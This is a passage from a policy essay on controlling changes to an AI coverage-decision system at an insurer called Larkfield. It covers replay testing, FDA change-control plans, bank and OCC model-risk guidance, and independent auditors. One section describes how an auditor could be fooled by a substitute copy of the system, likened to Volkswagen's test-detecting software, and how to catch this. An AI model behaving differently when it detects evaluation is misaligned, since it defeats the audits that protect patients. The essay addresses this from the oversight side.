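A hospital or regulator can use the estimate of extra denials to judge whether the change is material without running its own test. Every decision letter would also show the configuration number, so a discharge planner could tell whether two different answers came from the same version.

If Larkfield discovered the stricter limit only after it was in use, the notice would also need to say when the limit had applied. Larkfield should then reopen the affected denials itself, since most patients don't appeal.

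### Advance plans for medical devices

US regulators already use a similar process for medical devices. A manufacturer with a predetermined change control plan can update AI software without a new application for each covered change (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan in which the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will test them and what results they must achieve, and assesses their benefits and risks. The August 2025 version of the guidance keeps these three parts.

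Several features of the FDA's rules would suit Larkfield. The manufacturer must fix its acceptance criteria before it makes a change. Changing the plan itself generally requires another FDA review, so the manufacturer can't simply widen a margin after a bad result. If an update fails the test, the manufacturer will probably need new authorization to release it. Departing from the plan can lead to seizure of the product or a court order. The FDA also recommends that the device's labeling warn users that updates may affect its performance, describe the changes made so far and explain how users will learn of new ones, for example through a version history.

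The rules also limit the effect of many small changes. Some manufacturers get clearance for a new device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, the new device must be compared with the older device as it was before any changes under that plan. This requirement serves the same purpose as Larkfield's fixed starting configuration.

But a coverage system like Larkfield's is generally not a medical device, so Larkfield would have to adopt such a plan voluntarily. The approach also works best for changes that a manufacturer can describe in advance, and Larkfield may know little about its vendor's next model. Larkfield would also need to add an equivalence margin, because the FDA asks whether a device remains safe and effective, not whether its decisions stay the same.

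### Bank guidance on model risk

US bank regulators have had detailed guidance on checking models since 2011, but the version they rewrote in April 2026 doesn't cover generative AI. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, describes good practice as testing a model before first use, monitoring it afterward and keeping an inventory of models. It also recommends "effective challenge", or critical review by experts with enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get changes made. When a vendor customizes a model for a bank, the bank should document, justify and evaluate the adjustments, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

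The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't binding. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

The guidance covers conventional credit-scoring models but excludes generative AI, AI agents and simple rule-based software. Suppose a lender used a language model to extract facts from applications, then applied its lending rule with fixed code. This design makes silent drift easier to control, but the guidance would cover neither part.

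According to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, the agencies said in April that they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. In November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners named after the federal government's new term for AI. The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses, and mainly addresses the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance excludes.

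The OCC suggests judging a system's risk by its possible consequences, its authority and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how advanced it is. By that standard, a one-line cutoff that decides who gets a loan could need stronger controls than an advanced model that drafts internal emails. Under the OCC's framework, as summarized in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may reassess the risks after a material change and update its record of what the system is allowed to do. Its internal reports may cover significant changes, and its monitoring may look for rare but harmful events as well as average performance. The framework sets no enforceable standards, so it does not require a bank to replay old cases or tell applicants that a criterion has changed.

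### Deadlines, urgent fixes and outdated medicine

Vendors' deadlines could leave Larkfield too little time for this process. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, and Illinois requires at least 60 days' notice to providers. If Larkfield operated under both rules and waited for the retirement notice before testing a replacement, it would have too little time left to give providers the required notice of any change it found. It should instead test new versions when the vendor releases them. An open-weight model would avoid forced retirement, but Larkfield would have to run and secure it, and it might be less capable.

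Security fixes sometimes can't wait for a full replay test. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may urgently need a model before anyone has validated it, and suggests limiting its use, monitoring it more closely and telling the people affected about its limitations. Larkfield could install the fix immediately but let the new configuration approve requests, not deny them. All other requests would go to reviewers who don't see the new model's assessment. If the replay test later showed a material change, Larkfield would know which decisions to recheck.

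Stability isn't always good for patients. If the old configuration wrongly denied 100 requests and the new one corrects them all, a replay test will show 100 changed decisions and may block the release. Physicians therefore need to read a sample of the changed decisions before anyone rejects an update, and the committee can then adopt the correction openly. Even so, some patients could miss a useful new treatment during the notice period.

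Larkfield could reduce this drawback by applying more generous criteria immediately and giving advance notice only of stricter ones. That works for a single rule, such as a longer limit on therapy notes. It is harder with a new model, which usually makes approval easier for some patients and harder for others. More generous criteria also aren't always safer, because an insurer may have tightened a rule after learning that a treatment harms people.

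### Gaming the test and approving a stricter rule

Larkfield should publish its method, margins and results but keep its test cases private, because a vendor could include published cases in its training data. The FDA recommends that test data be independent of the data used to develop a device and generally come from different sites.

Hospitals can also adapt to published criteria. Larkfield wants planners to get a fresh therapy note when the notice asks for one, but a planner may instead copy an old note and change the date. Keeping the criteria secret would do little to prevent this, because hospitals learn them from denials anyway. Occasional checks against the therapist's own records would work better.

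Good records also don't stop a company from deliberately becoming stricter. UnitedHealthcare's committee tentatively approved a tool after recording in its minutes that early tests had increased denials. A similar committee at Larkfield could call a new limit a "clarification" and approve it without a notice. The rule requiring a public notice for any material change in a replay test would make this harder, provided the committee can't also choose the margin or the cases. The Federal Reserve guidance warns about conflicts of interest between the people who develop a model and those who validate it. At Larkfield, nobody with a savings target should approve a release.

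### Outside auditors

An outside auditor can check whether Larkfield follows its own process, but only with enough access. The committee's minutes and test reports would show whether the paperwork is complete, but to check the test results, the auditor needs to choose its own cases and run them through both configurations.

Larkfield could still give the auditor a copy of the system that differs from the one it uses for patients. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test. To guard against this, the auditor should draw a random sample of real decisions, check them against the timestamped hashes and replay them on the copy. If the copy denies far fewer of these requests than Larkfield did, it is probably not the system that decided them. The auditor should also interview reviewers, because the hashes would not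 show that a manager had told them to deny more requests.

Patient files and vendors' trade secrets make full public access unrealistic. An auditor bound by confidentiality could read the prompt and replay real files, then publish only the change in denials and the criteria involved. That is more access than the plaintiffs in the *Lokken* case received. The auditor would still need a commercial vendor's agreement to inspect the model's weights.

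An auditor has a conflict of interest if Larkfield chooses it, pays it and can replace it next year. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, tested a different arrangement for pollution audits. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

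The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Emissions are also easier to measure than the strictness of a coverage decision. Still, the same arrangement could work for insurers. Each would pay into a fund in proportion to its number of requests, and CMS or a state regulator would assign the auditors and recheck some of their work. The computing would probably cost little compared with the physicians' time. Reviewing 400 files at 15 minutes each would take 100 physician hours, or 200 if two physicians read each file independently.
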